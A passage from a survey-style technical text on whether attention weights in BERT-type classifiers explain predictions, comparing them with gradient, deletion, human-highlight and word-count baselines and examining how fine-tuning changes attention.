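*Learning to Explain* uses a small network to combine attention weights. For each token, the network receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer, one from the [CLS] row and one from the [CLS] column for each of the 12 heads. It has one hidden layer of 16 units and outputs the probability that a person would mark the token as important. BERT itself stays unchanged. In each experiment, the network trained on two tasks and then scored words for a third. The table gives its F1 overlap with annotators' choices, alongside the results of fixed methods.

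| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| Learned combination | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The learned combination uses only attention weights as inputs, but the rule for combining them is learned from words highlighted by people or, for most of the sentiment and grammar training highlights, by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People annotated the test texts for those two tasks. The gain is therefore in plausibility and is not evidence of faithfulness, especially since half of the inputs are last-layer weights that cannot affect the label.

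Chrysostomou and Aletras added a different kind of learned information, a score for every word in the vocabulary that doesn't depend on context. Their classifiers multiply each token's weighted vector by its word's score before adding the vectors up. With the simplest version, ranking BERT's tokens by attention times gradient required deleting 29% of them instead of 52%. But these scores resemble the weights in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and are not attention. They also change the classifier, and gradients, integrated gradients and word deletion usually needed fewer deletions in the changed classifiers too. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the classifier being easier to explain.

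An explainer can learn to score words without using attention weights. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a network to predict LIME and SHAP scores from BERT's vectors for [CLS] and each word, and reports about 92% agreement with those methods. These scores describe the classifier's behaviour rather than readers' opinions, so the network's faithfulness is limited by that of LIME and SHAP.

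### What agreement with human highlights measures

Tongloy and colleagues found that ranking tokens from last to first agreed with human highlights better than every method in their table. This ranking scored 0.59, compared with 0.54 for attention, without using the classifier. Deleting its top token flipped only 6% to 8% of labels. Putting the rarest content word of the second sentence first scored almost as well on agreement (0.58), and deleting that word flipped 21% to 24% of labels. Annotators for this task mostly mark late, rare words, so a ranking can score well on agreement by putting such words first.

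Random ranking's win on the grammar task probably has a similar cause. Annotators marked an average of about 15 tokens per sentence, so few tokens were left for a method to exclude. The test also had only 161 sentences, too few to tell the fixed methods apart.

A faithful explanation can lose points when it is scored against the words a person marked as relevant. If the clinical classifier discussed earlier had learned to recognise orthopaedics notes by a patient's name, an accurate word list would include the name and be marked down for it, because a doctor would not have marked the name as relevant.

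### Planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data so that they don't have to guess which words a classifier uses. For example, they could insert a meaningless token, "zq", into some of the training texts and label all of those texts positive. After training, they check that adding "zq" to new texts reliably makes the prediction positive. If it does, a faithful method should rank "zq" at or near the top of the list of important words for those texts.

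In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol of this kind for developers who want to detect shortcuts based on particular words. They compared many configurations of the four most popular salience methods for text classification, varying details such as how to reduce a word's gradient to a single score. Some configurations that earlier researchers had dismissed as inferior found the planted shortcuts better than the ones they had recommended. Gradients can therefore be used to rank words in several ways, and a comparison with attention depends on which one the researcher picks.

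The study is about salience methods, so it is more useful for choosing an alternative to attention than for judging attention. The closest evidence on attention comes from Pruthi and colleagues, who penalised models for attending to words known to be relevant. The models performed about as well as they did without the penalty, so attention can miss relevant words when training discourages attention to them. Attention might find these words much better in an ordinary classifier, which has no such penalty.

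A single planted token that always determines the label is easier to find than evidence spread over a paragraph. A method that finds a planted token such as "zq" may still miss the driving words when the label depends on irony or negation.

### Objections to deletion tests

*Learning to Explain* objects to deletion tests because of unnatural text and redundancy, and because the tests have no independent record of the right answer. It concludes that agreement with people is a more principled standard where human understanding matters most. The objections are reasonable, but human approval can't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

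Researchers can reduce the problem of unnatural text by choosing carefully what replaces the deleted words. Saifullah and colleagues masked random parts of the input with several replacements, including the mask token, the padding token and a vector of zeros, and chose the one that lowered accuracy least. All of the replacements remove the same words, so they attribute any extra drop in accuracy mainly to how unnatural the resulting input is. For one model's text input, the mask token lowered accuracy least.

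Random deletion is also a useful control. In Tongloy and colleagues' experiment, deleting a random token flipped 5% to 6% of labels, so general damage to the sentence can't explain most of the 34% flipped when attention chose the token. The control is imperfect because deleting a noun may damage a sentence more than deleting a comma.

Circularity is harder to remove. A method that ranks tokens by the effect of deleting each one will almost certainly have the best flip rate, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the ranking. Saifullah and colleagues likewise used the same replacement values to compute occlusion scores and to evaluate them. Occlusion therefore ranks first partly because of how the test is designed. Attention doesn't have this advantage, so its second place is more impressive.

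The metrics don't always agree either. Saifullah and colleagues found that several faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other but not with two others, monotonicity and infidelity. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1 for each text, and it was usually 0 because any small irregularity counts as failure. Nearly all methods had the same infidelity score.

Even methods with good average scores can explain the same model in opposite ways. For a classifier of scanned documents that uses both text and images, raw attention placed up to 80% of the most important features in the image, while integrated gradients placed most of them in the text. Both were among the three best methods overall. Each would seem to show clearly whether the classifier relies on the text, but at least one would be misleading.

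### Replies to Bastings and Filippova

Eggen and colleagues defend attention by arguing that an explanation should draw on mechanisms known to be central to the model, a property they call architectural faithfulness. They add that comprehensiveness and sufficiency score explanations only by effects on the output, whereas attention describes how information moves between tokens. That is a good reason to use attention for studying how information moves. It doesn't answer Bastings and Filippova's argument, which is about finding the words relevant to a prediction, because a word's relevance to a prediction depends on its effect on the output.

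Another argument for attention is that it takes less computation, since the weights are available after running the classifier once. Gradient times input needs one additional backward pass, integrated gradients may need 50 or more, and deleting the words of a 200-word text one at a time needs 200 further runs. With a model the size of BERT, even 200 runs per text are practical for a few texts, but the computation adds up over a large corpus.

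The recent comparisons are a stronger reply to the original argument. On Transformers, attention has matched integrated gradients and clearly beaten gradient times input, the simplest gradient method, so switching from attention to that method could make a word list worse. The comparisons also support part of the original argument, since deletion does better than attention wherever it is practical to run, and attention improves when combined with gradients.

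### Different word lists from retrained classifiers

All of these comparisons treat the trained classifier as fixed. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They used the same training texts each time and changed only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the output layer, the order of the texts and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

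The word scores came from relevance propagation, a method from Chefer and colleagues that traces the output back through the network, including its attention layers. For two short news texts, the correlation between different models' word scores was only 0.15 and 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Restricting the comparison to the 100 models with the closest accuracies did not raise the correlations (0.13 and 0.38). On one article that three models all labelled correctly, two emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the third emphasised political actors such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne".

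Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternatives, these models may have learned to use different words. Deleting the words from each model's input would help distinguish that from noise in the scoring method.

Rönnqvist and colleagues found similar instability in keyword lists for whole classes. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual BERT-type model, 100 times to recognise kinds of web text such as narratives and how-to guides, with a new random split of the data each time. They averaged the integrated-gradient scores for each word. The ten highest-scoring words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", and each of the ten was selected in only one to three of the 100 runs. They held out about a third of the texts for explanation in each run, so even a word that appeared in only one text could have been selected in about 33 runs. The highest-ranked word selected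 in more than 70% of runs was "abstract", in 45th place.

To collect 100 stable keywords per class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. A linear classifier based on word counts produced more consistent keywords. After similar filtering, its top 100 appeared in an average of 92% of runs, compared with 74% for XLM-R. Its overall F1 score was only about three points lower (65% against 68%).

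## Do classifiers attend to anything that word counts would not find?

Rönnqvist and colleagues' linear classifier did nearly as well as XLM-R using only word counts, so someone who wants keywords for a labelled corpus could rank words by their counts, called a frequency baseline, without using a Transformer. If the most attended words match the baseline, listing them adds little to what the labelled texts already show. If they differ, the model may have learned something that counting misses, or attention may be a worse guide than counting.

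A frequency baseline alone can't explain a classifier's decisions, because it is computed without the model. A word can reliably predict a label even when the classifier relies on another word that carries the same information.

### Ways to rank words by counting

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and no word occurs twice in the same review. The table shows how many reviews contain each of five words, and each word's score on six measures.

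| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Document frequency | Inverse document frequency | Chi-square | Information gain | Proportional difference | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 150 | 50 | 200 | 1.61 | 62.5 | 0.047 | 0.50 | +100 |
| dull | 10 | 90 | 100 | 2.30 | 71.1 | 0.058 | 0.80 | −80 |
| waste | 2 | 38 | 40 | 3.22 | 33.8 | 0.030 | 0.90 | −36 |
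| zither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.00 | +1 |

Document frequency is the number of texts that contain a word. Inverse document frequency (IDF) reverses that order and gives rare words high scores. With N texts, of which D contain the word,

IDF = ln(N / D)

TF-IDF multiplies this by the number of times the word occurs in a text. If a new review contains "film" three times and "dull" once, "film" scores 0.67 and "dull" scores 2.30. None of these measures uses the labels in its standard form.

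Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the word had nothing to do with the label. If P positive and M negative texts contain the word, and the two classes are the same size,

χ² = N(P − M)² / (D(N − D))

Information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning whether a text contains the word:

IG = H − (D/N) × H₁ − (1 − D/N) × H₀

Here H is the entropy of the labels, which measures uncertainty in bits. H₁ is the entropy among texts that contain the word, and H₀ is the entropy among texts that don't. Half the reviews are positive, so H is 1 bit, and knowing whether "dull" occurs reduces it by 0.058 bits.

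Categorical proportional difference is simpler. For two labels it is

CPD = |P − M| / (P + M)

With more labels, one calculates it for each label against the rest and keeps the largest value.

These measures rank even five words differently. Document frequency ranks "film" first, although the word does not help predict the label. Proportional difference ranks "zither" first based on one review. Chi-square and information gain give high scores to words that are both fairly common and unevenly distributed across labels, so they rank "dull" first.

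If the words that get the most attention are also those with the highest document frequency or IDF, the model prefers common or rare words, which it could do without seeing any labels. A match with chi-square or information gain is more interesting because those measures use the labels. But they also give low scores to very rare words, so word frequency could still explain part of any match.

### Attended words in scientific abstracts

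Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021), in *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, compared attention with four of these measures. They fine-tuned BERT to sort the abstracts of scientific articles into 22 research fields. They scored each word by the attention it received in the last layer, averaged over the heads, and kept the words that scored above the mean. This left 8,840 words, or 16% of the vocabulary.

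| Ranking | Overlap with BERT's attended words | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Document frequency | 60% | 0.86 |
| Information gain | 54% | 0.65 |
| Chi-square | 43% | 0.58 |
| Proportional difference | 12% | 0.77 |
| BERT's attention | – | 0.83 |

Some of the 60% overlap is expected by chance, because both lists come from the same vocabulary. Two lists of 8,840 words picked at random would share about 16% of their words. That baseline is probably too low for most of the measures. If neither list ever includes the rarer half of the vocabulary, two otherwise random lists would share 32%.

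The attended words therefore overlap with those chosen by document frequency, information gain and chi-square more than randomly picked words would. The overlap with proportional difference is 12%, which is below chance, probably because that measure ranks rare words like "zither" highly and the attended list leaves them out.

The largest overlap is with the one measure in the table that ignores the labels. The overlaps can't show whether BERT ignored the labels too, because a word can be both frequent and informative. A better test would take words of similar frequency, such as all those that occur in 100 to 200 abstracts, and check whether the ones BERT attends to have higher information gain than the rest.

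Some of the agreement with document frequency may also arise because the weights are summed over a corpus, so a word's total grows each time it occurs. BERT tends to give common words shorter vectors, so the attention they receive may contribute little.

Using the attention each word receives in the last layer is a more serious problem, because this measure averages the [CLS] row with all the other rows, and in that layer the other rows can't affect the label. The 8,840 words may therefore be a poor record of what this classifier used, however much they overlap with other lists.

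### Comparing the order of two lists

Overlap ignores order. Two lists can contain the same 8,840 words while one starts with "protein" and the other with "the". Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez therefore also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d)

A(d) is the share of words that the two lists have in common in their first d places. The sum runs over every depth d, starting from 1, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the first few places.

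In the film reviews, document frequency ranks the words film, great, dull, waste, zither, and chi-square ranks them dull, great, waste, zither, film. The shares of words the two lists have in common at depths one to five are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. If the lists are treated as identical beyond fifth place, rank-biased overlap is 0.81 with p = 0.9 but only 0.32 with p = 0.5. An overlap figure therefore means little without its p, and for lists of thousands of words, p has to be very close to 1 to give much weight to words below the top few dozen.

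### Relevance, stability and usefulness

Attention did better on another test, in which Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez used ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, to check how closely the words were related to the research fields. The attended words were more closely related than the words chosen by counting. This makes the attended list more plausible, but fine-tuning may not be the reason. Pre-trained BERT might already attend to technical terms in scientific text, and they didn't run the same test on BERT before fine-tuning.

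The lists from attention also changed little when the data changed. Attention scored 0.83 for stability, close to the 0.86 for document frequency, and chi-square scored lowest, at 0.58. Stability is easy to achieve with common words, because their counts hardly vary between samples.

But when Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez trained classifiers from scratch on the words in each list, the words chosen by chi-square and information gain gave better results than the attended words. They conclude that attention identifies words relevant to the domain, while BERT's contextualised vectors and output layer encode the information that separates the fields.

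That may be right, but these results fit other explanations. The new classifiers are not BERT and may need different words. The list of attended words may have done badly because it came from rows of weights that BERT's output layer never uses. Deleting attended words from the abstracts, and then deleting high chi-square words, would show which ones the fine-tuned BERT relied on. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez did not run this test.

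### Keywords from models and keywords from counts

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, reached a more favourable view of attention. They wanted to stop BERT-type classifiers from depending on a few keywords, and compared two ways of finding those keywords. One averages the weight from [CLS] to a word within each text and adds up the results over all the texts. The other is a version of TF-IDF that joins all the texts of a class into one long document, so it does use the labels. With C classes, of which Cₜ contain the word, the score is

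tf × log(C / Cₜ)

where tf runs from just above 0.5 for a word that occurs once in a large class to 1 for the most common word in the class. Each word keeps its highest score from any class.

In Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product, TF-IDF selected words such as "305" and "forerunner", while attention selected "watch" and "chips". Moon and colleagues say attention selects more general words that influence the prediction.

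The TF-IDF formula alone can explain the odd choices. A word that occurs once, in one class, scores about 0.5 × log 50. This is higher than the score of a class's most common word if that common word also occurs in at least seven other classes. Of the five film-review words, only "zither" gets a positive score. The other four score zero because they occur in both classes. This baseline is therefore easy to beat, and chi-square or information gain would have been a better test.

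Moon and colleagues also used the keywords in training. In one method, they hid the keywords and trained BERT to reconstruct them from the context. They measured how well the classifier recognised reviews from unfamiliar product classes, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. BERT scored 80.6 without the method, 80.5 with random keywords, 81.3 with TF-IDF keywords and 83.3 with attended ones. A second method hid the other words and penalised confident predictions. With it, BERT scored 81.5 with random keywords, 82.5 with TF-IDF keywords and 82.6 with attended ones.

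The advantage was less consistent for sentiment classifiers trained on one kind of review and tested on another. Across both methods and six pairs of datasets, attended words did better than TF-IDF words in eight of twelve comparisons and better than random words in seven. This is weak evidence that attention finds words that word counts would miss. The comparisons also measure how useful the words are for training, not their effect on the original classifier.

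In corpus linguistics, a keyword is a word unusually frequent in one collection of texts compared with another. In *Predictive keywords*, Kyröläinen and Laippala (2023) instead trained a linear classifier to tell news articles from personal blogs and took the keywords from it. They compared these keywords with those from text dispersion keyness, which applies a statistical test to the number of texts that contain each word. Counting texts rather than occurrences prevents one article that repeats a name 100 times from making that name a keyword.

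They argue that a classifier has an advantage because it can be tested on new texts. Researchers can check whether its keywords separate the two collections and how much the keywords change when the corpus changes a little. They report that the classifier's keywords were highly useful and linguistically relevant. But a linear classifier doesn't compute attention weights or use context, so although this is a better way to choose words, it isn't evidence that a Transformer finds anything word counts would miss.

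Kyröläinen and Laippala also cite an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that shows a weakness of keywords, whether they come from attention or word counts. A classifier that separated online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was correct 94.0% of the time on the original data, and 88.6% without author names and message headers. On similar messages from other sites, the first version was correct 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. Counting would probably rank the author names highly too, because they separate the labels in that corpus. When attention and counting agree on a word, both may have picked up a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere.

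### Attention to rare words in search models

The attended words in the scientific abstracts were mostly common ones, but some heads in search models give more weight to rare words. In *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022) studied BERT models that match search queries to documents. Within each query, they correlated the last layer's attention weights from [CLS] with the tokens' IDF, then averaged the correlations over all test queries.

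Before fine-tuning, the highest correlation for any of the 12 heads was 0.078. Ten heads had negative correlations, meaning they attended more to common words. Fine-tuning for search raised one head's correlation from 0.078 to 0.440 and another's from −0.278 to 0.513. In a variant that also used prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors to the model, three heads exceeded 0.3 and the highest reached 0.531.

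In eight of the fine-tuned model's heads, however, the correlation became more negative, so the average of the 12 correlations hardly changed, from −0.20 to −0.24. Averaging the heads before ranking words, as Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez did, can hide large changes in individual heads.

BERT had information about word rarity before fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues could predict a token's IDF from BERT's input vectors with a simple linear formula, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Fine-tuning for search may thus have taught a few heads to use this information, without teaching the model which words are rare. Choi and colleagues caution that a correlation doesn't prove that the model uses IDF.

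Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* by intervening in a model. BM25 is a standard search formula that combines IDF with the number of times each query word occurs in a document. Their model is a small BERT-type network that reads a query and a document together and computes a relevance score from [CLS]. They added a query word to a document, copied each head's output, one at a time, into a run without the added word, and measured the change in the score.

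Four heads each raised the score by more than 30%. In three of them, the attention from [CLS] to the query words had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.88 with IDF. The fourth attended mainly to common query words. Lu and colleagues also found a component of the model's input vectors that encodes IDF, and by changing it they could control how much a word mattered. In this model, attention largely follows word counts.

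These heads pass on more than a word count, however. Adding "Toronto" to a document about Quebec had its effect through the same four heads as adding "Quebec" again, and the two patterns of importance across heads had a correlation of 0.9996. IDF can predict which query word gets attention, but not that the model will treat "Toronto" as a partial match for "Quebec".

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) extended this to a much larger model, RankLLaMA, a 32-layer version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to rank search results. They left out attention to the first token, which acts as a sink. Fine-tuning raised attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19 and lowered it in layers 20 to 32.

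They then restored the original attention parameters everywhere except in six neighbouring layers, and repeated this for each such group. The more attention to rare words had risen in a group, the more that group tended to improve the ranking (rank correlation 0.92). Perlman and colleagues describe this result as correlational, and the groups overlap, so they are not independent observations. "Rare" here covers every word outside roughly the 180 most common, so the measure mainly separates content words from words like "the".

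Attending to rare words helps a search model because a rare word in a query narrows down the relevant documents. These results may not apply to sentiment classifiers, since a rare word like "zither" is no more useful for identifying sentiment than a common one like "dull".

### Signed frequency

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, explain mathematically why a classifier's attention might follow word counts. Their baseline is signed frequency, which uses the labels. For n texts of T tokens each, the signed frequency of word s is

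F(s) = (1 / nT) × Σ y × c(s)

where c(s) is the number of times the word occurs in a text and y is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The last column of the film-review table gives the sum before the division by nT. If each review has 200 tokens, "great" has a signed frequency of 100 / 200,000 = 0.0005 and "film" has exactly 0.

They analyse a classifier with one layer and one head, much like the toy classifier introduced earlier. Each word has a single vector E. The word's effect on the score is the product of E with a fixed output vector v, and its attention weight depends on the product of E with p, the vector for [CLS].

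Training starts from random vectors. These are almost perpendicular to each other, so every token gets about the same attention, 1/T, and the classifier gives each label a probability of about one half. In the first training step, each occurrence of a word in a positive text pushes its vector slightly along v, and each occurrence in a negative text pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. The pushes on "film" cancel out, while those on "dull" leave a net 80 in the negative direction. The one-step lemma states the result:

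new E = old E + (η / 2) × F(s) × v + error

Here η is the step size. One step therefore changes a word's effect on the score roughly in proportion to the word's signed frequency.

The lemma's guarantee is weak for models of realistic size. It limits the length of the error to 11η / d^(1/4), where d is the number of entries in each vector. Wu and colleagues used d = 2,048 in their experiments, which gives a limit of about 1.6η, more than three times the signed-frequency term's maximum of 0.5η. The part of the error along v may be much smaller, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that at this size.

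The first step does little to direct attention to the informative words. Wu and colleagues therefore freeze the word vectors and continue to train only p. Their token-selection theorem shows that p then grows without limit, which makes the attention weights more and more unequal. If p settles into a fixed direction, [CLS] eventually attends most to the words that reveal the label.

This result assumes that every text contains exactly one relevant word, which occurs only in texts with the same label, and that all other words have a signed frequency of exactly 0. A review that contains both "great" and "dull" violates this assumption, as does any corpus in which "dull" sometimes occurs in a positive review. The theorem also requires vectors with more than 10⁴⁴ entries, even for just two texts of two tokens each. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so attention may behave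 the same way in ordinary models, though only experiments can show whether it does.

The theorem doesn't rule out attention to irrelevant words either. A further lemma shows that p can't select every token in every text. Another gives a condition under which p selects only the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues expect the condition to hold when all the relevant words have equally strong signed frequencies.

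### Tests on film and business reviews

Wu and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. In both datasets, words strongly associated with either label had larger products with p, and so received more attention. The products with v separated positive from negative words. The theory's main prediction held in models that did not meet its assumptions, including a two-layer model that fitted the training data far better than the one-layer version.

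The plots of these results, though, use the difference between a word's positive and negative occurrences divided by all its occurrences, instead of signed frequency. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because it gives clearer pictures of real data. It is categorical proportional difference with a sign, except that it counts occurrences instead of texts, so it is nearly the same measure that had only a 12% overlap with BERT's attended words in the scientific abstracts.

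Data cleaning probably explains much of this difference. Wu and colleagues removed every token that occurs fewer than 50 times, which would eliminate "zither" and "waste" from the film-review table. Without rare words, proportional difference can no longer rank words at the top by accident. They also removed punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "was"). These tokens are the most likely to get attention without being informative, so removing them leaves out the hardest cases for the theory. The models were also small and had no pre-training, unlike BERT, which already has attention patterns from pre-training when fine-tuning starts.

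Despite these limits, signed frequency is a stricter baseline for attention than raw frequency. Raw frequency puts "film" first, so an attention ranking can seem informative just because it places "dull" above "film". Signed frequency gives "film" a score of 0 and puts "great" and "dull" at the top. It also keeps rare words like "zither" from ranking first, because a word needs many occurrences to get a high score. To show that attention finds something beyond this baseline, a researcher needs attended words that have a low signed frequency but still affect the decision.

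Signed frequency counts every occurrence of a word, so if one positive review used "zither" 100 times, the word would score as high as "great". Text dispersion keyness avoids this problem by counting each word only once per text.

### What single-word counts miss

Some words affect the label only in combination. Consider a corpus with four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| bad | negative |
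| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the three words occurs once in a positive text and once in a negative text, so its signed frequency, chi-square, information gain and proportional difference are all 0. Yet the words together determine every label. Deleting "not" from "not good" should change the prediction of any classifier that has learned this corpus.

Wu and colleagues' one-layer model can't learn that "not" reverses the sentiment of the word after it. The model's score for "not good" is a weighted average of the effects of "not" and "good". Since "good" alone is positive and "bad" alone is negative, "not" would need a negative effect to make "not good" negative and a positive effect to make "not bad" positive. A deeper Transformer can solve the problem by adding information from "not" to the vector at "good" before the last layer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that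 their analysis covers word frequencies but not the relations between words. They suspect that deeper models combine words in the early layers and then classify by the frequencies of the combinations.

A baseline that counts pairs of words would find "not good". Longer combinations soon become too rare to count reliably, so a Transformer is most likely to find something that counting misses in sentences whose meaning depends on distant words or irony.

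Attention may be least helpful in those sentences. Feng, Lin and Ma (2023) argue in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* that attention in text classifiers focuses too much on frequent sentiment words. In their example, "better" and "free" occur mostly in positive training texts. A test sentence uses both ironically, and "leave" reveals its negative meaning. The model attended most to "better" and "free" and little to "leave", and wrongly predicted a positive label.

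Feng and colleagues treat this as a fault in the attention weights. The weights are a poor guide to the sentence's meaning, but they may accurately explain the prediction, because "better" and "free" could well be the words that caused the model's error. Deleting them and checking whether the label changes would test this. Signed frequency would have picked out the same two words. A larger version of the test could compare words with similar signed frequencies to see whether deleting the more attended ones has a larger effect. None of the studies here that compare attention with word counts has done this.

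## How does attention change when a model is fine-tuned as a classifier?

BERT has attention patterns before it sees any labelled texts, so a large attention weight in a fine-tuned classifier may be left over from pre-training. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the attention weights. The difference for a single word is its attention shift. Describing the change across a whole model requires summarising millions of these differences, and every common summary leaves out some information.

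### Measuring the change

Suppose that one token in one head divides its attention among three tokens:

| | [SEP] | film | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

"Film" and "dull" have swapped places, which matters to anyone who reads the weights as a ranking of words.

Cosine similarity treats the two sets of weights, a and b, as vectors and measures how closely their directions match:

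cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Identical weights give a similarity of 1. The swap gives 0.98 because the large, unchanged weight on [SEP] dominates both sums. The similarity for the two words alone is only 0.60.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which Jain and Wallace used for their alternative weights, compares each set with the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2

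Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) has a maximum of about 0.69, and the swap gives only 0.026. Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) note in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* that JSD can miss changes in small weights when the large weights stay the same. Neither JSD nor cosine similarity shows which words gained attention.

Adding up the attention that goes to a class of words shows this, but it hides changes within the class. "Film" and "dull" are both content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words with a meaning of their own), so content words' share of attention is 0.20 both before and after the swap.

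Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, but not which tokens receive it. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical. When the output layer read only [CLS], the attention from [CLS] spread over many more tokens in the last three layers. The change was smaller when the output layer read the average of all the tokens' vectors. Some of the change may therefore depend on which vectors the output layer reads, whatever the task.

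### Which layers change most

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. One was SST-2, the film review sentences. The other six use pairs of texts, and the task is, for example, to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) or whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (MNLI). For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between the full matrices of attention weights before and after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 1,000 texts. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP.

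They concluded that these two layers encode task-specific features and account for the improvement from fine-tuning, which averaged 35.9 points. But a gain over BERT without fine-tuning can't show which layers' attention was responsible, because the output layer had presumably learned nothing yet. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 49.1% on SST-2, about the same as guessing.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern with JSD in the larger, 24-layer version of BERT. Fine-tuning on SST-2, MRPC and MNLI changed attention little in the low and middle layers and a lot in the last ones.

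A layer's attention weights can change even if its own parameters don't, because they also depend on the vectors it receives from the layer below. Small changes in lower layers could therefore add up to a large change at the top. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that changes to the middle and late layers' own parameters also contribute. They restored each layer's parameters in turn to their values from before fine-tuning and measured how much the model's final vectors changed. Restoring a middle or late layer changed these vectors more than restoring a low layer, which had little effect.

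Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each dataset with different random seeds and compared their attention. On SST-2 and MNLI, the two models' attention was similar in the low and middle layers but diverged in the last layers. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset, it diverged from about the ninth layer. The layers that fine-tuning changes most are therefore also those where attention varies most with the random seed. Before attributing a shift in these layers to the task, a researcher should check that it is larger than the difference between two seeds.

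Another problem is that both studies average over all the rows of each matrix. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can affect the label, and that is just one row in 50 for a 50-token text. The other rows still change during fine-tuning because every row in a head uses the same query and key matrices. Most of the measured change in the last layer may therefore have no effect on the label.

The choice of measure also affects how much change appears in the lower layers. Proskurina and colleagues compared JSD with their own measure, which is based on a graph that links two tokens when the attention weight between them exceeds a threshold. They used BERT-type models fine-tuned to judge English or Russian sentences. Their measure detected changes in the first six layers that JSD barely registered. In the English model, the most noticeable changes were still in the last four layers, but in the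 Russian model the changes grew steadily from the bottom layer to the top.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, studied the tokens' vectors instead of attention weights. They too found that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers, although training BERT to analyse grammatical structure changed most of the model. Fine-tuning had less effect on the vectors for sentences from outside the domain of the training data, so the texts used for the comparison can also affect the result.

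In left-to-right models, the layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the important ones. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment, translation and question answering. For sentiment, they masked the words that most clearly expressed it and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the resulting change in the label scores. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were not necessarily those whose attention had changed most. The researchers describe the relation between change and importance as weak.

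### Attention to special tokens and to kinds of words

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning directs attention to particular kinds of words. For each head, they measured how much attention nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received. If a text contained several words of one kind, they kept the highest value. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks with text pairs, and to negation words on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The weights on these words were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

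Early layers attended more to [CLS] and later layers more to [SEP] on all seven tasks. In the last layer, [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on four tasks and to punctuation on the other three. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that heavy attention to particular tokens comes mostly from pre-training, not from linguistic reasoning about the task.

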